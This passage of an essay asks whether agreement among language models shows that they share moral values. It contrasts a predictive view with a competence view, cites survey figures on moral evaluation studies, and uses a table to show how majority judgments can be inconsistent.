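How much of this evidence we need depends on what a value is. On one view, a value is a stable disposition to choose in certain ways. Ye and colleagues take a similar approach to measurement. They use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a language model's responses, without claiming that a mental state lies behind it. Seror uses the phrase "moral mind" in an equally modest sense.

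On this view, a cluster is evidence of shared values if it predicts new choices. Researchers can test this by predicting a model's answers to unseen scenarios, first from the other members of its cluster and then from all the other models. If the first method is right 90% of the time and the second 89%, the cluster adds almost nothing. If the second is right only 75% of the time, the cluster's members share something that other models lack. None of the main clustering studies made this comparison. It would be worth making because it requires no theory of machine understanding and shows how well clusters predict what a model will do next, which is what users most need to know.

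On the other view, a value requires reasons or understanding. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of competence that involves motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. On this view, being able to predict one model's answers from another's does not show that they share a value, just as two spam filters that block the same fraudulent messages don't share a commitment to honesty.

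Existing studies provide little evidence about competence in either sense. Of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues, 68 evaluated verdicts and 33 also asked for justifications, but none tested whether a model's justification was the basis for its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable, which means that they reach verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make understandable mistakes. Two models could both meet this standard and still disagree about the dying mother.

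The two views are closer in practice than they sound. According to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues argues that moral competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. The invented models A and B illustrate why. We can predict their split over the ambulance if we know that one follows a person's wishes and the other follows the majority, but not from their four matching answers.

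### Why agreement does not make models right

Even if leading models really did share a value, it could be a bad one. Agreement is good evidence when judges make their mistakes independently, but models' mistakes are not independent, because the models learn from overlapping text and similar tuning.

Matching human opinion doesn't solve this problem. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 scored models against a reference answer, often from crowdworkers or experts, while only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no single correct answer to match. They also point out that combining many people's judgments can produce an inconsistent set of views.

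The same can happen with models. Suppose three of them judge whether a man did wrong, and all accept that he did so only if he made a binding promise and broke it:

| | Binding promise? | Broke it? | Did wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority view is that the man broke a binding promise and did nothing wrong.
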